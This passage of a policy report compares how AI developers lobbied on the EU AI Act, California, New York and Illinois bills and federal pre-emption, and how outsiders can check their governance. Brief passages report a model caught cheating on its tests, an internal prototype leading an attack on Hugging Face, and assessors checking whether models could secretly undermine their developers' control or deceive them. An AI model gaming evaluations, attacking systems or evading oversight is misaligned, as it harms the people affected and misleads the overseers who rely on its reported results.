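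Brockman and Amodei, leaders of the two mission-governed developers, put their own money into opposing political networks, so having a public mission did not lead them to the same politics. Brockman's choice was closer to Meta's than to Anthropic's. The policies each side's money supports are better evidence of its motives than the amount it gives. In July, Anthropic called for governments to have the power to slow or block the release of dangerous models, a power that would also apply to its own models.

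## Positions taken on particular laws

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed over California's first major AI safety bill in 2024, and again in 2026 over an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability for disasters. Their positions have otherwise moved closer together, mainly because OpenAI now supports the kind of state safety rules it used to resist. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon have generally tried, often through trade associations, to keep states from regulating AI.

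### Seven measures and six companies

- The EU AI Act (2024) sets rules according to risk and requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious dangers.
- California's SB 1047 (2024) would have required precautions against catastrophes from developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train.
- California's SB 53 (2025) requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.
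- New York's RAISE Act (2025) imposes similar duties, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.
- Illinois's SB 315 (2026) adds a yearly independent audit.
- Illinois's SB 3444 (2026) proposed to shield developers from liability for catastrophes they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety reports.
- Federal pre-emption would override state AI laws with a national law or order.

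In the table, "trade group" means that the company belonged to an association that opposed the measure but is not known to have taken a position of its own. The "code" is a voluntary EU code of practice that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act.

| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | Microsoft | Amazon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Accepted code, July 2025 | Sought narrower rules, Sept. 2022; accepted code, July 2025 | Accepted code, July 2025 | Refused code, July 2025 | Signed code, Aug. 2025 | Signed code, Aug. 2025 |
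| SB 1047 | Support if amended, July 2024; cautiously favorable, Aug. 2024 | Opposed, Aug. 2024 | Opposed unless amended, mid-2024 | Objected, June 2024 | Critical letter, 2024 | Trade group, 2024 |
| SB 53 | Supported, Sept. 2025 | Asked for other rules to count instead, Aug. 2025 | Trade group, 2025 | Called it a positive step after signing, Sept. 2025 | Trade group, 2025 | Trade group, 2025 |
| RAISE Act | Thought it too broad, June 2025; welcomed final law, Dec. 2025 | Welcomed final law, Dec. 2025 | Trade group, 2025 | Trade group, 2025 | Trade group, 2025 | Trade group, 2025 |
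| SB 315 | Negotiated amendments, May 2026 | Praised it, May 2026 | Trade group, May 2026 | None known | None known | Trade group, May 2026 |
| SB 3444 | Opposed, April 2026 | Supported, April 2026 | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| Federal pre-emption | Opposed ten-year ban on state laws, June 2025 | Asked for relief from state laws, March 2025 | Lobbied for ban, June 2025 | Lobbied for ban, June 2025 | Lobbied for ban, June 2025 | Lobbied for ban, June 2025 |

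Trade-group membership is weak evidence of what a company wants, because members may not share every position the group takes. Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that all the major developers, including Anthropic, were lobbying against SB 1047 themselves or belonged to groups that were. Members can still benefit from a group's lobbying without having to defend it in public.

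### What Anthropic asked for in SB 1047

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the California Senate passed it 32–1 in May. In a letter dated July 23, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written but would if the legislature made all the changes the company proposed.

Anthropic objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", meaning the state's power to penalize a company for inadequate precautions before anything had gone wrong. It argued that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so officials might impose the wrong ones. It wanted each company to write and publish its own safety plan. If a substandard plan then contributed to a catastrophe, the company would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

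This approach relies on companies' fear of having to pay for a disaster, but a company can't pay more than it has. If a developer worth $20 billion contributes to $200 billion of damage, its owners lose at most $20 billion, and the victims or the public bear the rest. Such a company has too little reason to prevent the largest disasters, which the bill was meant to address.

Wiener amended the bill in August. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the changes described by Nathan Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, and by Anthropic. Calvin worked at the time for an organization that backed the bill.

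| Anthropic's request | What the legislature did |
| --- | --- |
| Limit penalties before harm to missing plans, false statements and imminent catastrophes | Limited civil penalties to violations that caused harm or imminent danger, but let the attorney general seek court orders earlier |
| Abolish the proposed Frontier Model Division | Abolished it, but gave some of its powers to an existing agency |
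| Make the quality of a safety plan a factor in liability | Agreed |
| Remove references to perjury | Agreed |
| Remove a rule on uniform prices for computing and AI models | Agreed |
| Remove a duty on cloud companies to identify large customers | Refused |
| Allow 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident | Refused |
| Narrow whistleblower protections | Eased some duties concerning contractors |

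The pricing rule bears most directly on market power. It would have required developers and cloud companies to keep a uniform price schedule, which might have stopped them from giving favored customers better terms. Anthropic said the rule had nothing to do with catastrophes and might have unintended effects on the market. Calvin reports that both start-ups and larger companies had raised concerns about it. Anthropic had a reasonable case for a narrower bill, but it was still a company with a safety mission asking legislators to drop a limit on how it could sell its products.

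In an August 21 letter signed by Dario Amodei, Anthropic (2024) told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", but that it was not certain of this. Anthropic had reserved the right to withhold support if it did not get all the changes it asked for. It did not get all of them, so it went further than it had promised, though it did not ask Newsom to sign the bill. Anthropic also described the likely burden on "companies like ours" as feasible.

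### How OpenAI, Google and Meta responded

OpenAI (2024) wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that Congress and federal agencies should regulate advanced models because the dangers concerned national security. He also argued that state rules could drive engineers and companies out of California. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize "a single provision of the bill", according to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*. Wiener was nearly right, since Kwon mentioned a few provisions but objected to who would enforce them.

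OpenAI's preference for federal rules would be more convincing if it had backed a federal equivalent of SB 1047. Kwon listed three bills in Congress that OpenAI supported, on a government AI safety institute, researchers' access to computing, and education, but none would have imposed comparable duties on developers. Anthropic also thought the federal government was in principle the better regulator, but it doubted that Congress would act in time. The two companies therefore disagreed mainly about what states should do until Congress acted.

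Google warned that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta's objection was more closely tied to its business, because it let other developers download and modify its Llama models and could not recall the copies. In its June letter, Meta complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*.

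The August amendments partly addressed Meta's objections by exempting anyone who spent less than $10 million modifying an existing model from the bill's duties. An industry coalition said in a letter published by the trade association CCIA (2024) that developers would still face "untenable liability risks". Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not people used them in risky settings.

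Elon Musk had urged California to pass the bill. His company xAI had already given up its status as a benefit corporation, so the head of a leading developer could support the bill without a public benefit charter. OpenAI did not support it, even though a nonprofit controlled the company.

### OpenAI's requests in Brussels

OpenAI's public and private positions had already diverged over the EU AI Act. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable models, and he then toured the world calling for regulation. That June, *Time* published documents obtained from the European Commission through its freedom-of-information requests. They showed that in September 2022 OpenAI had argued against automatically treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk", a category with much stricter duties.

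OpenAI said that EU policymakers had asked for its views and that it had commented on the draft from experience. The two positions could also be consistent, because Altman wanted licenses for future models much more powerful than GPT-3. But OpenAI asked for strict rules on models it had not yet built and lighter rules on the models it was selling. Voters who heard only the speeches would not have known about the request for lighter rules.

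### The subpoenas to OpenAI's critics

In 2025 OpenAI used its legal defense against Musk to subpoena records from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. Calvin, by then at the advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home in August with demands for documents. The demands covered his private communications about SB 53, which Encode was then supporting in the legislature.

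In October, Kwon said OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode to find out who funded the group and whether Musk had coordinated with it, since Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's case. He described such subpoenas as routine in litigation and said OpenAI had not opposed SB 53. Encode denied that Musk funded it.

It was reasonable for OpenAI to ask about funding, since a rival could have been secretly paying for the criticism. Communications with legislators about a separate bill are much harder to connect to a dispute over OpenAI's restructuring, unless OpenAI had grounds to think that Musk was also behind the bill, and it has published none. Responding to a subpoena requires a good deal of time and legal fees from a small nonprofit, so the demands could discourage critics even if that wasn't the aim. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly said he was uneasy about them.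 Nobody has shown that the nonprofit's board approved the subpoenas or tried to stop them.

OpenAI had lobbied on SB 53 that same August. Lehane (2025), in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*, asked Newsom to accept compliance with other rules in place of California's. A developer that had signed the EU code would count as "presumptively compliant", as PYMNTS reports, and agreements with a federal testing center would also help it qualify. This would have spared OpenAI some duplicate paperwork, but it would have left California relying on a European code and on voluntary federal agreements that it could not enforce.

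Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic said the law would formalize practices that it and other leading developers already followed, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by abandoning them. The law gives companies 15 days to report an incident, the period Anthropic had requested in 2024.

### The campaign to override state laws

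OpenAI asked the White House in March 2025 for relief from the hundreds of AI bills then before state legislatures. In May the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta urged the Senate to keep the provision, according to a *Financial Times* report summarized in PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules*. Amodei argued against the provision in the *New York Times* in June because it would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

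The Senate struck out the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. The companies' allies tried again in the autumn. CCIA estimated that a ten-year pause would save the federal government $600 billion (S&P Global, 2025), but the estimate depended partly on tax revenue from an AI-driven boom that CCIA expected. In December a leading House Republican said that the annual defense bill "wasn't the best place" for pre-emption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

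President Trump then signed an executive order that told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' funding. Such an order can pressure states but doesn't repeal their laws. The privacy group EPIC has made this argument against every such move since, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

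Supporters of pre-emption have gradually asked for less:

| Date | Proposal | What it would do to state laws |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | Budget bill | Block most AI laws for ten years |
| March 2026 | White House framework | Replace them with uniform federal rules, including on developers' liability |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act | Pre-empt for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Set one national standard for transparency, audits and reports on catastrophic risk |

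Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026) reports that state lawmakers still feared losing their powers under the June draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group that thought the draft did too little about the dangers of AI. The FRONTIER Act offers more in exchange for pre-emption. It would require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on a developer's size, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

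Congress is not known to have passed any of these proposals by early December 2026, and unfinished bills expire when the new Congress meets in January. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that any pre-emption law will need support from both parties. The Democrats' victory in the midterms makes it even more likely that such a law will need that support.

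The industry has also sought uniform rules through the states. In May, Illinois senators advanced SB 315, which is modeled on the California and New York laws. Capitol News Illinois reported that lawmakers were seeking a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. If several large states pass nearly the same law, companies get most of the convenience of a federal law.

### OpenAI's turn toward state regulation

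OpenAI changed its approach to California legislation in the summer of 2026. On August 22 it asked legislators to strengthen SB 53 by having developers monitor advanced models during training and testing, according to the writer Alex Goryachev. OpenAI cited the Hugging Face incident as evidence that voluntary measures had not been enough. A week later OpenAI (2026) wrote to Governor Newsom in support of SB 1119, on children's use of companion chatbots. By September 9 it had also endorsed bills on independent risk assessments, AI auditors and biological threats, as Nair reports for the news site Forkast.

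The request about training would impose real duties on OpenAI, which makes it more persuasive than a general call for regulation. OpenAI also had practical reasons to make it. State officials were investigating the company, and a rule that applied to everyone would make its competitors pay for the same controls it now had to build anyway. Other executives had changed their minds about regulation because federal action was unpredictable. The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026) reports that some in the industry wanted formal rules after the export controls on Anthropic and a government-managed launch at OpenAI.

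The OpenAI Foundation controlled the company before and after this change, so nonprofit control cannot explain it. The incident and the investigations are more likely causes.

OpenAI had taken a different position on liability that spring, when it supported SB 3444 in Illinois and said such laws could reduce serious risks while keeping the technology available. Anthropic opposed the bill because it would let developers escape responsibility. The bill would have given Anthropic the same legal protection as OpenAI, so Anthropic's opposition is better evidence of restraint than its support for SB 53, although opposing the bill also improved its reputation.

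Anthropic's part in SB 315 is less clear. Amendments negotiated with the company, a safety group, a state agency and Republican senators specified that the law created no new civil liability, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Nobody has publicly identified who asked for that wording. The amendments also delayed a start date from 2027 to 2028, and in the final law the 2028 date applies to the audits.

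### Permission to slow down together

In June 2026 Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in AI development. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that antitrust law might prevent such a pause. A company can lawfully delay its own model for any reason, but if three competitors agree to delay theirs, customers lose the benefit of competition between them, and courts may treat the agreement as an illegal restraint of trade.

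An agreement among AI developers to slow down may violate antitrust law even if its motive is safety. In a 1978 case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger. Developers who defended their agreement by saying that racing was unsafe would be making a similar argument.

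In July, more than 1,200 AI workers asked Washington for help with a plan to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). That month, Senators Banks and Schiff proposed a narrow antitrust exemption for sharing information about threats (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*). Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. A few days later, Chris Lehane said OpenAI had been talking to Anthropic and Google about safety for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*).

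Subscribers soon sued. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) describes their claim that the four companies harmed paying customers by coordinating to slow development. The plaintiffs will have to prove that the companies agreed to hold back products, not just that they discussed safety.

Companies then asked for more than the July bill offered. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

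Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many favored official guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Companies can already ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a planned agreement. This seems a better first step than a broad exemption, because officials could approve a specific pause while forbidding the companies to discuss prices or divide up customers.

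### The proposal for capability limits

On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

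They suggested measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability p at each of N steps, its perplexity is

exp(−(1/N) × the sum of ln p over all N steps).

A model that always gives the correct word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. If that probability rises to one half, its perplexity falls to 2. Lower scores mean better prediction, and a limit would bar developers from going below a set score without approval.

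Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push developers toward reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore obey the limit and still build a far more dangerous model.

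Kaplan's objection is strong, and he published the figures, which suggests that Anthropic took the idea seriously. Neither company has accepted a binding limit. How much developers would give up by accepting one depends on where they set it. If no company expects to reach the limit for two years, they give up nothing in the meantime.

### Do safety rules protect incumbents?

Critics of SB 1047 argued that it could concentrate AI in "a few deep-pocketed tech behemoths", as Fortune (2024) put it. If complying with a law cost every developer $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, but less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its third-quarter rate of sales.

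The thresholds spare small companies most of this burden. SB 315's main duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the law firm Akerman estimates that this covers perhaps a dozen companies. California and New York have similar thresholds. A start-up below the thresholds pays nothing, so these laws give it a slight advantage over Anthropic until it crosses them.

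SB 1047 was a harder case because its threshold depended on the cost of training, not on revenue. A new company could raise $200 million, spend most of it on one model and fall under the bill before it had any customers. Small companies that used free models could also have suffered if Meta had stopped releasing them. These were fair criticisms, but the largest companies did not appear to see the bill as helping them. Transformer found that no big technology company publicly supported it.

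A subtler version of the charge fits the later laws better. Leading developers may not need rules that destroy small rivals if they can get lenient rules that replace stricter ones. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. Defenders can answer that a legal duty prevents companies from quietly dropping a practice when it becomes expensive. Illinois's audits also go beyond what most developers were already doing.

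An antitrust exemption gives the most reason for suspicion, because the companies would directly benefit from less competition. They could spend less on the next model while still charging for the current one. However, a limit on the most advanced models would also give smaller developers time to catch up, unless the leaders could decide who could approach the limit. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down* calls the accusation that large developers want to shut out rivals "a charge, not a proven motive".

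### Why most stances reveal little about motive

A position is informative only if companies with different motives would take it at different rates. Suppose that a company devoted to safety would support SB 53 with a probability of 90%, and one devoted to profit would do so with a probability of 75%, because the law is cheap and improves its image. Someone who thought the two motives equally likely before seeing the company's support should now put the chance that it is devoted to safety at only about 55%:

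0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.75) ≈ 0.55

If the probabilities for a more expensive law were 60% and 10%, support would raise the estimate to about 86%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Anthropic's opposition to a liability shield is more informative than its endorsement of SB 53, and why OpenAI's request for rules on training is more informative than Altman's 2023 speeches.

Even if a company's position on a law were convincing evidence that it cared about safety, that would not show whether its governance structure was the reason. Neither the Long-Term Benefit Trust nor the OpenAI Foundation is known to have approved, changed or blocked any of these positions. Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about SB 1047 and SB 3444 even though both had a public mission, and Google joined the talks about safety without having one in its charter.

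## What outsiders can check

Anyone can look up who elects Anthropic's directors. Outsiders would need meeting minutes, emails or testimony to learn whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust has ever changed a manager's mind. Even that evidence would not settle some questions, such as whether Anthropic would have refused the Pentagon's terms if it had never created the Trust.

| Subject | Checkable from public records | Checkable only by someone with access | Not checkable now |
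| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Voting rights | Which shareholders elect which directors | Private understandings about how to vote | How Anthropic's founders would vote in a serious dispute with the Trust |
| Trustees' use of their powers | Which directors they have elected, and their published comments | Whether they have objected to a plan or threatened to remove a director | What they would do in a conflict that has not happened |
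| Reasons for delaying a release | The company's dates and explanation | Test results, spare computing power, sales forecasts, and who asked for the delay | Whether the same managers would have waited under a conventional charter |
| Lobbying aims | Total spending, bills discussed and published letters | Instructions to lobbyists and private comments on draft laws | How far executives believed their own arguments |
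| Compliance with safety policies | The policy and whatever results the company publishes | Full test results, computer logs and internal decisions | Whether the policy prevented a disaster |

Companies probably hold records that would answer most of the questions in the "with access" column. Courts, regulators, evaluators and employees can each reveal some of those records, but nearly all of their recent work has been about safety.

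### Securities filings

Since listing on the stock market, Anthropic has been subject to the same disclosure rules as Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. It must publish regular accounts and, before each annual meeting, a statement describing its directors, their pay and their dealings with the company. WJLTA's *The LLM Public Offering* (2026) predicted in March that a prospectus would reveal more about the economics of AI development than any private funding round had. The prediction was right about finances, since outsiders can now see Anthropic's losses, computing bills and dependence on a few large customers.

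The filings are less informative about disagreements. A listed company must report the results of shareholder votes but not board votes. If Anthropic's directors split four to three over a military contract, they would not normally have to disclose it.

Outsiders can sometimes learn why a director resigned. Under the SEC's standard rules, a listed company must report a director's departure within four business days. If the director left because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, and its executives knew this, the company must also describe the disagreement. Jay Kreps resigned from Anthropic's board six months before the listing, so the rule did not cover his departure. It also doesn't cover the trustees, who are not directors, so one could resign in protest without any filing.

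Under Delaware law, anyone who buys a share can also ask to inspect board minutes and the papers directors received, if they have a proper purpose such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. The $2 million minimum for suits over the duty to balance does not apply to these requests. But judges want some evidence of wrongdoing before they order an inspection, and companies usually insist that the shareholder keep the documents confidential.

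Americans for Financial Reform, an advocacy group, argues that going public brings less accountability than it once did because policymakers have weakened the checks on corporate insiders. Anthropic's founders can outvote everyone else in any case, so public shareholders mainly gain information. OpenAI is the only one of the six companies whose accounts outsiders cannot read, because its draft prospectus is still confidential.

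### Reports and audits under state law

State AI safety laws are stricter about content than Delaware's rules on public benefit reports, which let the board choose its own measures.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. For models they use only internally, like the prototype that led the attack on Hugging Face, they must send summaries of the risks to the state. The law forbids false statements about catastrophic risks or about compliance with the framework. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which is about what Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter.

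State officials learn much more than the public does. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish if they describe the kind of material they removed and why. California's public records law does not cover the incident reports, and the state anonymizes its own summaries of them. The public will therefore learn that serious incidents happened, but not always at which company.

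New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. These could reveal the most about compliance, because an auditor can compare a company's claims with its internal records. How much they reveal will depend largely on the standard that auditors apply. An audit will be hard to fail if it measures a company only against its own framework and that framework promises "appropriate" safeguards.

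SB 53 frameworks must describe the internal governance practices used to implement them. Readers can learn which executive or committee has the authority to stop a release, but not how often it has done so. The law does not require the frameworks to cover prices, customers or political donations.

### Court cases and investigations

Court cases, especially Elon Musk's against OpenAI, have revealed more about overseers than any report. But the parties to a lawsuit look for evidence that will help them win, so Musk's lawyers had little reason to establish how long the Safety and Security Committee had delayed OpenAI's models. Judges also let companies keep trade secrets under seal, and a settlement can end a case before anyone testifies.

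Government investigators can demand documents before they sue. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed to CBS News that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers (*FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*). Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. In each subpoena, which runs to more than 50 pages, the FTC asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Curi's article, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). The agency also plans to make top executives testify.

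The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did. A company that advertises a safeguard it does not use may be deceiving its customers, whatever its charter contains. The FTC normally keeps the documents it collects confidential unless it brings a case, so the public may see none of them.

*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a small nonprofit that tests AI models. The investigation could reveal what conditions developers impose on their evaluators, but it could also make METR more careful about what it writes down.

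State investigations have concentrated on OpenAI. *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026) reports that 42 attorneys general are examining how the company treats users, their data and children. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*'s list of what their June subpoena covers, which includes advertising and "user engagement and retention". Of the known investigations, this one comes closest to examining how OpenAI seeks market share. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also subpoenaed the company over the hacking risks of its models, according to Law360's *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*. He later sued it over the Hugging Face incident.

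Bonta and his Delaware counterpart can also question OpenAI under the restructuring agreements, but the public learns little from this. The two published audits of OpenAI's promises had to rely on outside evidence. An expert told Fortune (2026) they would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 agreement to get a better price for its shares. Those negotiations could be as private as the ones in 2025.

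### Transparency and safety scores

Several groups publish scores that cover both kinds of company. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, scores each developer out of 100, with one point for each listed fact it discloses about its main model and its business. The AI Safety Index comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology. A panel of outside experts reviews evidence on 35 indicators and awards letter grades, with an A worth 4 points. The scores below come from the December 2025 editions.

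| Company | Transparency Index (out of 100) | AI Safety Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 46 | C+ (2.67) |
| OpenAI | 35 | C+ (2.31) |
| Alphabet (Google) | 41 | C (2.08) |
| Amazon | 39 | Not graded |
| Meta | 31 | D (1.10) |
| Microsoft | Not scored | Not graded |

On transparency, Anthropic and OpenAI averaged 40.5 in 2025 and the three platform firms averaged 37. That gap means little, particularly as OpenAI scored below Google and Amazon. In the 2024 edition, Microsoft (62) and Meta (60) were well ahead of Anthropic (51) and OpenAI (49). IBM, a conventional corporation with shareholders, had the top score in 2025 with 95, so a company evidently does not need a trust or a foundation to disclose a great deal.

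The Transparency Index measures only disclosure, so a company that describes harmful practices in detail could score higher than one that uses data responsibly but says little about it. The standard for disclosure can be demanding. OpenAI had stated that it trained its models on public internet data, material from partners, and information from users and paid trainers. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gave it no point for explaining how it acquires data, because that answer was too general.

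Anthropic and OpenAI have a clearer lead on the AI Safety Index, where they averaged 2.49 compared with 1.59 for Google and Meta. This index is meant to assess conduct. In the survey for its July 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked developers how long outside evaluators had continuous access to a model before release, and whether evaluators could publish without the company's approval. But the companies supplied the answers. The scores also reflect a company's legal structure and mandate, so Anthropic and OpenAI can earn credit for the arrangements whose effect is in dispute. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent the most extreme dangers.

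*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), by Jennifer Wang and colleagues, scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting their model weights, the files a thief would need to copy a model. Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had disclosed, so some that scored zero may have good security they haven't made public.

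Outsiders can check whether and when a developer publishes safety documentation more easily than they can check its security. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published the model's safety documentation. The next month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Outsiders could spot both lapses without inside knowledge, and the two companies have different governance structures.

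### OpenAI's embedded assessors

Outside evaluators have usually tested finished models with limited access and on terms the developer set. When METR (2026) published its results on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had needed to approve the post. The post still reported that METR had caught the model cheating on its tests more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup, but readers could not know what the approved version left out.

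After the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman then pledged "employee-like access" at OpenAI on September 12. Later that month, OpenAI published principles for such work, including time to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors.

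| Assessor | What it will examine | Known terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apollo Research, which studies deceptive AI | Whether models could secretly undermine their developers' control, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six staff for four months |
| Goodfire, which analyzes the inner workings of models | Models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, with some published |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
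| Transluce, a nonprofit research lab | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

The assessors have deeper access than outsiders have had before. They can see unreleased models, training records and the monitoring systems meant to catch misbehavior. But Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

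Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not "employee-like". By December 4, Apollo was also complaining about limited access. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Nightingale's researchers think Apollo may be unable to reach a definite conclusion.

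OpenAI and the assessors share control over publication, but OpenAI has more of it. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and can request the removal of confidential information. Transluce may not publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the similar terms that Apollo accepted. OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavorable. But if an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

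The assessors did win the right to describe these limits. Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement, and Transluce will list the access it was denied. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right as essential. Readers who learn that OpenAI withheld the records behind a claim can at least trust it less.

Mowshowitz welcomes the program and considers the assessors credible, but thinks the program falls short of Altman's pledge. He has doubts about Goodfire's role, which looks to him more like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. That refusal is a good sign of independence, although an assessor has a reason to stay on good terms with a client that might still want to buy it.

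Under the most interesting term for governance, Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes directly to it. The public will not see these exchanges. The findings will give the committee's part-time directors an independent source of information, which they apparently lacked before the Hugging Face attack, but the directors may not act on them. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such assessments may achieve little if their findings carry little weight in a company's decisions. None of the four assessors is assigned to examine the committee.

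### Employees who speak up

Employees see more than any auditor, and SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports and tell their directors about them.

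The protection does not cover a salesperson who thinks a contract violates the company's mission, or a lobbyist who thinks the company's private aims contradict its public ones. The law also does not list journalists or independent evaluators among the people an employee may safely tell.

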